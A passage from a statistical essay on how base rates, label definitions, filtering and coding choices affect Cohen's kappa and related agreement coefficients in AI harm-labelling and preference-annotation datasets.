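| India | 66 | 0.62 | 79 | 0.75 |
| Kenya | 63 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.37 |
| Nigeria | 33 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.34 |

Kenyan annotators flagged three times as many scams as adult tweets but had a lower kappa for scams, so rarity alone can't explain the differences in kappa. Rarity also can't explain why kappa for scams was twice as high in India as in Kenya, since scams were about equally common in both countries. The counts leave out the popular tweets that the kappas include, so small differences in this table mean little.

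The disagreement about scams also affects the study's findings. Tonneau and colleagues estimated how much more likely Twitter was to remove a scam than an ordinary tweet. The difference was 10 percentage points when they counted every tweet that any annotator had flagged, 29 points when they required a majority and 16 points when they required all three. The corresponding estimates for adult content were 13, 17 and 21 points. The conclusion that Twitter removed more scams than hate speech holds under all three rules, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how many annotators had to flag a tweet.

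Inattention may explain some of the missed scams. In every batch of 2,500 tweets, the researchers planted four known positives covering hate speech and the other categories, and they sent the batch back if an annotator missed one. This check should catch someone who has stopped reading, but it can't show that an annotator who passes would notice a subtle scam after hundreds of harmless tweets.

### When papers blame the prevalence effect

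When kappa is low but raw agreement is high, researchers often explain that a rare label has pushed kappa down. This is arithmetically correct, but it is reassuring only if the annotators agreed on the rare label, which needs checking each time.

In *SalamahBench*, the two experts also recorded which variety of Arabic each of the 1,440 responses was in, either Modern Standard Arabic or one of five regional dialects. They agreed on 98.1% of the responses, but kappa was 0.42. The researchers attribute the difference to a "prevalence effect", because the models answered almost entirely in Modern Standard Arabic.

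The published figures imply a chance agreement of 0.968, which means the experts used the dialect labels about 47 times between them. They disagreed on 27 responses, so they can have given the same dialect label to at most about 10. When one expert named a dialect, the other therefore gave the same answer at most 43% of the time. The experts were consistent in labelling ordinary standard Arabic, but not in labelling dialect. Anyone using the labels to study when models answer in dialect should take the kappa of 0.42 seriously.

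In this case the disagreements had little effect. A third person settled them, and the final labels put just 22 responses in a dialect. The main finding, that models rarely answer in a dialect, would hold even if all the disputed responses were in one.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the benchmark of coding agents, includes comparisons that no kappa could settle. For one measure, a language model judges whether an agent exhausted computing resources, for example by running an infinite loop. On code-writing tasks, the judge flagged 35% of runs by an agent called Agno with GPT-5, but 0.33% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages are all multiples of one in 600, which suggests 600 runs per combination of agent and model, and only two flagged runs for Gemini.

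Two flagged runs are too few for a reliable kappa, as was one patient per doctor in the rare-disease example. If a second judge also flagged two runs, kappa would be 1 with both flags in common, 0.50 with one and about zero with none. Raw agreement would be at least 99.3% in every case. The GPT-5 runs contain about 211 flags, so they would give a much more informative kappa for the same judge and rubric.

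Reporting raw agreement alongside kappa, as some researchers do when they expect skewed labels, doesn't resolve such cases. Raw agreement is higher for scams than for adult content, and higher for the dialect labels than for nearly everything else in the first table. It would be more useful to report how many items both annotators gave the rare label.

### Red-team labels and the number of categories

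The red-team figures from Ganguli and colleagues are older and less detailed. They recruited 324 crowdworkers to attack language models in conversation and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the transcripts on the same scale. Half of these transcripts came from attacks on a model prompted to be harmless, and half from attacks on a model trained to be harmless with human feedback.

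Fleiss' kappa for the four raters was 0.32. Reducing the scale to two labels, with ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success, raised it to 0.49. Also leaving out the attacker's ratings raised it to 0.55. The transcripts and the other raters' original ratings were the same throughout.

Fleiss' kappa counts a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale as a complete disagreement, the same as a 0 and a 4. Merging the points into two categories removes disagreements between points in the same category, but it also reduces the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa therefore rises only if the observed disagreement falls by a larger proportion.

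Ganguli and colleagues don't give the figures needed to show this for their own ratings, but the *SalamahBench* responses follow the same pattern. The experts disagreed on 315 responses with three safety labels and on 204 with two, a 35% reduction. Expected disagreement fell by only 9%, from 54% to 50%, so kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.71. A paper that uses two labels can therefore report a higher kappa than one that uses three or five, even if its annotators are no more consistent.

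Agreement rises when the attacker is left out, which suggests that attackers and reviewers judged success differently. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If all four called attacks successful about equally often, an average of 0.49 over all pairs and 0.55 among reviewers implies an average of about 0.43 for the pairs that include the attacker. Attackers were rating their own work and knew what they had been trying to achieve. The published figures don't show whether they counted more attacks as successes than the reviewers did, or just different ones.

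We can't tell how often the raters agreed without knowing what share of the attacks they called successful. A kappa of 0.49 means 75% raw agreement if that share was half, and 84% if it was a fifth. Attackers reported success in about 35% of attempts, but that rate is for all 38,961 attacks, on models of several sizes and kinds, not for the 1,000 reviewed transcripts. Converting the kappa to another task's base rate would require more assumptions.

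Ganguli and colleagues describe kappas of 0.49 and 0.55 as "poor to fair agreement", although both are "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. They also say that Fleiss' kappa can fall to minus infinity, which would mean no agreement. But with four raters it can't go below −0.33, and unrelated ratings should give a value near zero. Their caution is still sensible, because raters who disagree this much about what counts as a successful attack will produce noisy estimates of a model's safety.

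### Definitions can set the label rate

*SalamahBench* shows how much the definition of a harm label can change its rate on the same items. Its researchers ran three automated safety classifiers on the same 49,620 responses from each of three Arabic language models. One classifier, Qwen3Guard, can label a response "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, so its results depend on whether "controversial" responses are counted as unsafe.

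| Share of responses flagged | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, controversial counts as unsafe | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial counts as safe | 1.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category as unsafe rather than safe at least doubles the share of responses it labels unsafe, for every model. This choice also changes the maximum possible kappa. For Karnak's responses, the maximum between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 is 0.56 if controversial responses count as unsafe and 0.98 if they count as safe. Between the stricter version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, the maximum is 0.06. Two papers could therefore report very different agreement between the same two classifiers on the same responses only because they treated "controversial" differently.

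Researchers can also change the label rate by filtering the items first. Tonneau and colleagues asked two annotators whether tweets that already had a majority label of hate were also violent, and got a kappa of 0.65. About 8% of these tweets were violent, compared with 0.025% of all tweets.

If the annotators had searched all the tweets for violent hate, they would have had far more chances to flag tweets wrongly. If each had wrongly flagged one in every 5,000 tweets, with no overlap between annotators, and otherwise judged as before, kappa would have fallen from 0.65 to about 0.38. The published figures therefore don't show that people find violence easier to recognise than hate, for which the three-way kappa was 0.50.

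That 0.50 is also a poor measure of agreement about hate speech, because it covers three labels and is influenced more by merely offensive tweets, which the researchers found to be far more common than hateful ones. Of the 423 tweets that ended up with the label "hateful", 103 had been called hateful by all three annotators, 151 by two and 169 by only one. (The first author reviewed every tweet with at least one such label, and annotators discussed those without a majority.) This points to considerable disagreement about hate, but the breakdown leaves out tweets whose "hateful" labels the researchers overturned, so it can't be used to calculate a separate kappa.

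### A sample made for testing classifiers

Filtering also changes the base rate when researchers use it to choose responses for testing an automated judge. To get enough unsafe responses, *SalamahBench* chose its 1,440 test responses so that at least one classifier had flagged about half of them. In the final labels, experts rated 610 of the 1,440 (42%) unsafe.

When controversial responses are counted as unsafe, Qwen3Guard's labels matched the experts' on 84.7% of this sample. It flagged 543 of the 610 unsafe responses and 153 safe ones. Kappa calculated from these figures is 0.69. But Qwen3Guard flagged 48% of the sample and only 11% of the full collection.

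In the test sample, experts confirmed 78% of Qwen3Guard's flags and called 9% of its unflagged responses unsafe. If both proportions hold in the full collection, then by a rough calculation about 17% of all responses are unsafe, raw agreement rises to 90%, and kappa falls to 0.57.

The classifier's apparent sensitivity changes even more, from 89% in the test sample to only 52% in the full collection if the same proportions hold there. The sample contains relatively few of the unflagged responses, so it includes few of the unsafe ones that Qwen3Guard misses. The 52% estimate assumes that the sampled responses are typical of their kind, which is doubtful because the researchers gave each harm category equal weight. It still shows that measured accuracy can depend on how researchers chose the sample, so sensitivity and specificity do not necessarily stay the same at a new base rate.

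### Ranking harm categories by kappa

Papers sometimes compare agreement across kinds of harm to show which are hard for annotators or automated judges to label. These comparisons are difficult to interpret without the label rates. *SalamahBench* doesn't publish kappas by category, but it gives enough detail to calculate them. The table shows the kappa between Llama Guard 4 and the experts' final labels for seven of the twelve categories. Each category has 120 responses.

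| Category | Unsafe responses | Raw agreement | Unsafe responses found | Kappa | Kappa if half were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 33 | 75.8% | 39% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Sex-related crimes | 33 | 73.3% | 12% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Sexual content | 45 | 72.5% | 31% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 63 | 65.0% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Intellectual property | 69 | 65.0% | 42% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
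| Hate | 42 | 62.5% | 5% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Violent crimes | 60 | 57.5% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Sex-related crimes rank near the top by raw agreement but near the bottom by kappa. Raw agreement is a bad guide here because Llama Guard 4 found only 4 of the category's 33 unsafe responses, and a classifier that called everything safe would have scored almost as high, at 72.5%.

The last column recalculates kappa for a 50% base rate, keeping the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each category fixed. The same categories remain weak or strong after this adjustment. Differences of a few hundredths aren't meaningful with 120 responses. Ranking categories by kappa therefore works reasonably well for base rates between 28% and 58%.

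The ranking is less reliable if harm is rare. At a base rate of 2%, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.49 for indiscriminate weapons and 0.23 for intellectual property, which had the highest kappa in the table. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged none of the 57 safe responses about weapons and 2 of the 51 about intellectual property. Those two false alarms hardly affect kappa in the test sample, but at a 2% base rate they are enough to reverse the order of the two categories.

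## Does kappa for preference labels mean the same as kappa for harm labels?

Kappa usually does not mean the same thing for preference labels as for harm labels. When annotators compare two responses shown in random order, they choose "first" and "second" about equally often. Chance agreement is then close to 50%, and kappa is raw agreement on a different scale. Kappa for harm labels also depends on how rare harm is, so the same value can reflect very different levels of accuracy on the two tasks.

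### Random order keeps chance agreement near 50%

If the order is random and neither annotator favours a position, both have a label rate of 50% for "first". Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa simplifies to

κ = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1

Raw agreement of 73% therefore gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

A slight bias towards one position barely raises chance agreement above 50%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators preferred the second response overall in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no clear winner in the rest. Among the tasks with a winner, the split was 53 to 47. Two annotators who each chose at those rates would agree by chance 50.2% of the time.

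*AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in language models, reports raw agreement and kappa for three pairs of annotators. The pairs agreed on which response was better 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6% of the time. The formula gives kappas of 0.22, −0.02 and 0.25, and the published values are 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23.

Yes-or-no questions about preferences can produce very uneven labels, which can make kappa low even when annotators almost always agree. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether models apply remembered user preferences in the right situations. Two annotators labelled whether a preference applied to a situation. They agreed on 99.25% of these labels, with a kappa of 0.985, which implies that they used "yes" and "no" about equally often. On another label, they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because nearly all the labels fell in one category.

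### The same choices can give two different kappas

Researchers can record a preference by position ("the first response is better") or by system ("model X's response is better"). Raw agreement is the same either way, but kappa can change a lot. Suppose two annotators compare systems X and Y on 100 pairs. Each prefers X in 90 pairs, and they agree on 88:

| | Coded by system (X or Y) | Coded by position (first or second) |
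|---|---|---|
| Both choose X, or both choose first | 84 | 44 |
| Only annotator 1 does | 6 | 6 |
| Only annotator 2 does | 6 | 6 |
| Both choose Y, or both choose second | 4 | 44 |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Coding by position tests whether annotators pick the same response from a pair. This suits data for training a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences without knowing which system wrote each response. Coding by system tests whether annotators agree on the exceptions, where Y beats X. Each annotator preferred Y in ten pairs, but only four of those pairs were the same.

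When labels are coded by position, a shared general preference for X counts as agreement beyond chance. If each annotator had picked X in a random 90% of pairs, regardless of anything else in the responses, they would have agreed on 82% of pairs, and kappa would have been 0.64 by position and 0 by system. Counting that preference as agreement is justified if X writes better responses, but less so if the annotators only recognise its style.

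When preference labels are coded by system, kappa depends on how often labellers prefer one system to the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Suppose two labellers each had those preference rates and agreed on 77.3% of pairs in both comparisons. If their labels were coded by position, kappa would be 0.55 in both comparisons. If they were coded by system, it would be 0.11 for the comparison with GPT-3 and 0.45 for the comparison with GPT-3 with examples.

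Published datasets differ in how they record the choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* and its successor ask annotators to choose between "Response 1" and "Response 2", so their kappas are calculated from position labels. *SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be more helpful without becoming less safe, replaced the systems' names with "Response A" and "Response B" but reports wins and losses by system. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stores each comparison as a preferred report followed by a rejected one.

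If a preference dataset stores the winning response first and a researcher later adds a second annotator, treating the stored order as the label makes the original annotator appear to have chosen "first" every time. Kappa is then 0 however often the second annotator agrees. Shuffling the order within each pair before calculating kappa solves the problem.

### What a "tie" option does

A tie option adds a third label. If both annotators call a share t of pairs ties and split the rest evenly between "first" and "second", chance agreement is

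p_e = t² + (1 − t)²/2

| Tie rate of both annotators | Chance agreement | Kappa at 73% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.58 |
| 40% | 34% | 0.59 |
| 67% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.21 |

If raw agreement stays fixed, ties raise kappa unless they make up more than two-thirds of the labels. In practice, a tie option also changes raw agreement, because annotators can disagree about whether a difference is big enough to count.

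To see the combined effect, suppose that 60 of 100 pairs have a clear winner, and two annotators agree on 54 of them. The other 40 pairs are so close that the annotators choose at random. If they have a tie option, each uses it on a random half of the close pairs. These are the expected results:

| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tie option | 100 | 74% | 0.48 |
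| Tie counts as a third label | 100 | 69% | 0.52 |
| Pairs with a tie from either annotator left out | 70 | 84% | 0.69 |

The annotators' judgement is the same in all three rows. Adding the tie option lowers raw agreement but raises kappa, and leaving out the ties raises both.

When nearly every pair is a tie, preference labels behave like labels for rare harm. *SHARD* used an automated judge to compare responses from before and after training, and the judge rated almost all pairs equally harmless. Two other judges agreed with it on 94% to 99% of harmlessness comparisons, depending on the model. Agreement on helpfulness was lower, at 74% to 92%, but most of the harmlessness agreement is on ties. If two judges each rated 99% of pairs as ties, 98.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.35, and 99.2% would give 0.60.

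The human check in *SHARD* shows a similar contrast. Three crowdworkers compared responses to each of 50 prompts, with a tie option. The judge matched the majority more often on harmlessness (81.6%) than on helpfulness (75.5%). But Fleiss' kappa among the crowdworkers was 0.48 for helpfulness, and for harmlessness it did not pass the paper's threshold of 0.4.

### Graded preferences and filtered annotations

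Many datasets also ask how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* uses six scores, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For such scores, researchers usually report weighted kappa with quadratic weights:

weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between annotators' scores) / (mean squared difference expected from independent scoring)

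When the order is random, both annotators' average scores are close to zero, and the denominator is about twice the variance of the scores. Annotators who use the ends of the scale therefore get a higher kappa, as in Quarfoot and Levine's simulation.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. The final scores had a standard deviation of 2.04 for general prompts and 1.70 for multilingual ones. If these approximate the spread of individual scores, the mean squared difference between annotators was about 0.87 for general prompts and 0.83 for multilingual ones. The multilingual annotators were at least as close to each other, but they gave milder scores. They worked for a different vendor, which may have trained them differently.

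Filtering has a much larger effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated weighted kappas for two datasets with all the annotations included. These can be set beside the HelpSteer figures:

| Preferences | Filtering | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, four annotators per pair, ties allowed | None | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, difference between two helpfulness ratings | None | 0.389 |
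| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | None | 0.489 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Three closest scores kept, pairs with a wide spread dropped | 0.843 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Pairs with no overall winner also dropped | 0.878 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Three closest scores kept, pairs with a wide spread dropped | 0.890 |

Each HelpSteer pair had three to five annotators. The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other, then dropped pairs where those three spanned more than two points. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but the resulting kappa no longer measures how well two annotators agree.

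The spread rule can produce a high kappa even from random labels. If three people each picked one of the six scores at random, the rule would keep 28% of the pairs, and those pairs would have a weighted kappa of 0.83. With five people, the rule would never drop a pair, because at least three of them would always favour the same response, and scores that favour the same response are at most two points apart. The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 shows that the HelpSteer annotators weren't guessing, and it is the only one of their three figures that describes ordinary agreement between annotators.

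### Agreement in preference datasets since 2019

The early preference papers reported raw agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two. They agreed with the authors on 38% of summaries and 44% of texts written to have a positive sentiment. With four options, chance agreement is about 25%, so the kappas would be roughly 0.17 and 0.25.

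*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) switched to having labellers compare two summaries at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine outputs at a time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke the model.

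Later projects often collect separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences for the same responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared this with asking for a single overall preference. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, also reports agreement separately for the two. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, checked agreement between people on 300 samples.

The last column of the table gives 2p_o − 1, which assumes two labels in random order. A dash means the agreement figure was reported without a rule for handling ties.

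| Source | Who was compared | Ties | Raw agreement | Kappa (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers and researchers | Left out | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | Left out | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced training data | Allowed in rankings | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other labellers | Allowed in rankings | 77.3% | 0.55 |
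| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | Left out, with the weakest preferences | about 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | Crowdworkers | – | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | Crowdworkers | – | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Crowdworkers | – | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students | – | 70% | 0.40 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Students | – | 86% | 0.72 |
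| *TaP* | Human annotators | – | nearly 80% | nearly 0.60 |

Chance agreement is 50% in every row, so skewed labels can't explain why these kappas range from 0.23 to 0.72. The differences must come from the pairs being compared, the question asked or the people labelling them.

### Close pairs, different tastes

Kappa for preference labels depends on how close the paired responses are in quality, much as kappa for harm labels depends on the base rate. Suppose two annotators choose independently, and each prefers the first response in a given pair with probability π. They agree on that pair with probability π² + (1 − π)². If the order of the responses is random, chance agreement is ½, and kappa is the average of (2π − 1)² over all pairs. Close pairs have π near ½, so they lower kappa.

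The Bradley–Terry model, which many researchers use to train reward models, sets π = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the gap in quality between the two responses. Kappa would be 0 for pairs with no gap, 0.21 for a gap of 1, 0.58 for a gap of 2 and 0.82 for a gap of 3. A dataset with more close pairs therefore has a lower kappa even if the annotators are just as careful.

Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. These rates correspond to kappas of 0.30 and 0.60. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%, but their labels were then no longer independent.

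How researchers build the pairs can raise or lower agreement. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. Ouyang and colleagues' rankings include more pairs with a clear winner, since a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, only eight of which are adjacent in rank. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) generated deliberately different responses. This doesn't necessarily increase agreement, because responses that differ in values can divide annotators more than two bland ones.

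Zhang and colleagues found that many disagreements are matters of taste. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. They significantly preferred opposite responses on only 11% and 15% of pairs. In a sample of all the pairs with disagreement, response length contributed to 38% and 44% of disagreements, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Better training would not remove most of this disagreement, and a low kappa doesn't show that the annotators were careless.

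Annotators can also be inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that individual annotators gave to responses to similar prompts. The typical annotator's scores conflicted by 15 points or more on over half of the prompt pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these changes may be justified because the prompts weren't identical, but stable differences in taste can't fully explain why annotators disagree.

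Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed least when they had to weigh helpfulness and safety together, presumably because different people weighted the two differently. *BeaverTails* (2023) at first had crowdworkers judge safety and rank the responses in a single pass, but they disagreed so much about harmlessness that a large portion of the rankings was unusable. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) collected both separate and combined preferences, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends separate annotation to questions about images.

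Annotators don't consistently agree more or less about harm than about helpfulness. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed slightly less about safety than about helpfulness, while the students in *RMB* agreed much more about harmlessness. One plausible reason is that some harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a dangerous answer, while others compare two mildly unsafe responses.

Selecting annotators has less predictable effects. Ouyang and colleagues chose their training labellers using a screening test, partly for agreement with the researchers, but these labellers agreed with each other less often than labellers who had not taken the test.

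*AttuneBench* allows a rough comparison of skew with these other causes, because the same people gave both kinds of label. Its first two annotators had a kappa of 0.21 for preferences and 0.44 for a yes-or-no label, on which they agreed 76.4% of the time. If they had used "yes" and "no" equally often, the same level of agreement would have given a kappa of 0.53. Skew therefore narrowed the gap between the two tasks, and the lower preference kappa came entirely from lower raw agreement.

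### Setting a preference kappa beside a harm kappa

Readers can always convert a preference kappa back to raw agreement if annotators chose between two options in random order, but they can convert a harm kappa only if the paper also gives the label rates. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 for whether responses were harmful. For a single pair of annotators, a preference kappa of 0.31 would mean 66% agreement. A harm kappa of 0.31 would also mean 66% if each annotator called half the responses harmful, but 93% if each called 5% harmful.

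The difference in accuracy can also be large. Under the earlier model of independent errors, with equal accuracy on both labels, a preference kappa of 0.46 means that each annotator labels about 84% of comparisons correctly. To reach 0.46 on harm labels when 5% of responses are harmful, each must label about 95% of responses correctly. Annotators with the same kappa on both tasks would therefore make roughly three times as many mistakes on the preferences.

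The two kinds of kappa can also measure agreement about different things. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 preferences from clinicians who also rated the responses for harmlessness. The most preferred model received failing harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, and the third most preferred in 5.0%. These rates do not rank the models by safety, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Even so, clinicians who agree on which answer is better may disagree on whether either is safe.

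The comparison is fairest when the harm labels are close to an even split. The Arabic-speaking experts in *SalamahBench* called nearly half of the model responses unsafe, and they agreed on 85.8% of all the responses, with a kappa of 0.71. The students in *RMB* agreed on 86% of harmlessness preferences, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.72. The base rate gives neither group an advantage, but the students only had to say which of two responses was less harmful, while the experts had to decide whether each response was harmful enough to call unsafe. The similar kappas therefore don't mean that the two tasks were equally hard.

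## Do other agreement coefficients solve the problem?

No coefficient calculated only from two annotators' labels gives the same score for the same accuracy at every base rate. Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha fall when a label becomes rare, as Cohen's kappa does. PABAK and AC1 stay high, but they also give high scores to annotators whose flags are unrelated. Youden's J comes closest to separating accuracy from the base rate, but it requires a trustworthy reference label.

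The next table gives the main candidate coefficients for four sets of 1,000 responses. In the first three, the annotators agree on 95% of the responses. In the fourth, each annotator flags 5% independently of the other, and they agree on 90.5% only because both leave most responses unflagged.

| Coefficient | 95% agreement, each flags 50% | 95% agreement, each flags 10% | 95% agreement, each flags 3% | Unrelated flags, each flags 5% |
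|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| PABAK (Bennett's S) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

AC1 gives the unrelated flags the same score as those of the annotators who agree on 95% of an evenly split set. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reports the same pattern for simulated annotators who each applied labels to a random 20% of items. A coefficient of the Scott and Fleiss type averaged about 0, while PABAK averaged 0.36 and AC1 averaged 0.53.

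### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all pool the annotators' label rates. For two labels, Scott's pi is therefore given by the earlier formula for kappa at equal label rates, with p as the average rate, so skew lowers it in the same way. Skew has the same effect on Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two annotators. Alpha adds a small-sample correction that has little effect, raising the value from 0.1409 to 0.1413 for the annotators who each flag 3% of 1,000 responses.

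Pooling the rates removes one of kappa's oddities, but not the much larger effect of skew. When all the disagreements between those annotators went the same way, kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.16, but pi would stay at 0.14 because the average label rate is still 3%.

### PABAK and Bennett's S

PABAK fixes chance agreement at 0.5, whatever the label rates. For two labels it is the same as the S coefficient that Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954, which sets chance agreement at 1/K for K labels:

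S = (p_o − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Researchers have reinvented S repeatedly. Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* lists five later coefficients that Krippendorff showed to be equivalent to it. With two labels, S and PABAK both equal 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so a paper that reports both PABAK and raw agreement gives the same information twice.

The best argument for S is that its zero point is fixed. Erdmann and colleagues object that two kappas from different procedures use different chance corrections, so their scales have different zeros. They suggest S as one option when a label is very rare, because its zero always corresponds to labels that carry no information.

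However, a fixed zero doesn't make S a measure of the same skill on every task. If two annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity and err independently, then

PABAK = b(2Se − 1)² + (1 − b)(2Sp − 1)²

This is an average of two scores, one for harmful and one for harmless responses, weighted by the base rate. It stays constant across base rates only if the two scores are equal, which happens when annotators are equally accurate on both labels. The next table uses the balanced pair from earlier (Se = Sp = 0.9) and the cautious pair (Se = 0.7, Sp = 0.98).

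| Base rate | Balanced: kappa | Balanced: PABAK | Balanced: AC1 | Cautious: kappa | Cautious: PABAK | Cautious: AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The cautious annotators miss 30% of harmful responses at every base rate, yet their PABAK rises from 0.54 to 0.91 as harm becomes rare. Two annotators who never flagged anything would have a PABAK of 1. At a base rate of 5%, increasing the cautious annotators' sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut the number of harmful responses they miss by two-thirds but raise their PABAK only from 0.88 to 0.91.

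A high PABAK can hide a large difference in how often two sources issue a medical reminder. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* reports a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.85 for one computer-generated reminder about patients who should not receive a particular treatment. The published prevalence and bias indices imply that one source issued the reminder in about 1% of cases and the other in about 8%. The researchers applied the Landis and Koch scale to PABAK, and on that scale 0.85 is "almost perfect". *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* more cautiously warns that PABAK does not measure the same agreement as kappa and recommends it only as an addition.

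### Gwet's AC1 and the items people guess

Gwet wanted a correction for chance agreement that reflects what raters do. Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* starts from a remark by Grove and colleagues that clinicians classify textbook cases with little error and may guess on the rest. Only the guessed cases can produce agreement by chance. Kappa's formula treats every item as if the raters had labelled it independently, which Gwet considers unrealistic.

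AC1 is meant to estimate the share of items on which the raters agree, out of those that remain after removing every item on which they agreed by pure luck.

To calculate it, we need to know how often raters guess, which the labels don't reveal. As Vach and Gerke set out the derivation, Gwet assumes that a guessing rater flips a fair coin, so that two raters agree on half the items where at least one of them guesses. He then estimates the share of such items as 4p(1 − p), where p is again the average label rate. This is the variance of the labels divided by the largest variance possible. The reasoning is that evenly split labels may be a sign of coin-flipping. Half of 4p(1 − p) gives AC1's version of chance agreement:

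AC1 = (p_o − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

AC1's weak step is its estimate of how often at least one annotator guesses. The estimate is 100% of responses when annotators each flag 50%, 36% when they flag 10%, and 12% when they flag 3%. If someone guessed on every response, the annotators would agree on only about half, but in our first example they each flag 50% and agree on 95%. If annotators disagree only when someone guesses, 5% disagreement implies guessing on about 10% of responses, whatever the label rates.

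In safety work, the label rate often depends on how researchers collected the items. Adding a thousand cake recipes to a set of borderline medical questions would lower the estimated guessing rate, even though the annotators found the medical questions just as hard as before. For preference labels in random order, an even split is a result of the design and no sign of guessing. (AC1, PABAK and kappa are then practically the same anyway.)

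Gwet's case for AC1 also rests on the requirements he set for a reliability measure in 2002. AC1 meets them because it stays high at every base rate for the balanced pair and rises as harm becomes rare for the cautious pair, who recognise harmless responses better than harmful ones.

Gwet also presents AC1 as a cure for the paradox about unequal label rates. In the two experiments with 60% agreement, AC1 is 0.27 for the raters with similar label rates and 0.21 for those with very different ones, where kappa gives 0.13 and 0.26. But AC1 doesn't depend on the gap between the rates at all. Xie shows that it can be written using only raw agreement and the prevalence index:

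AC1 = (2p_o − 1 + PI²) / (1 + PI²)

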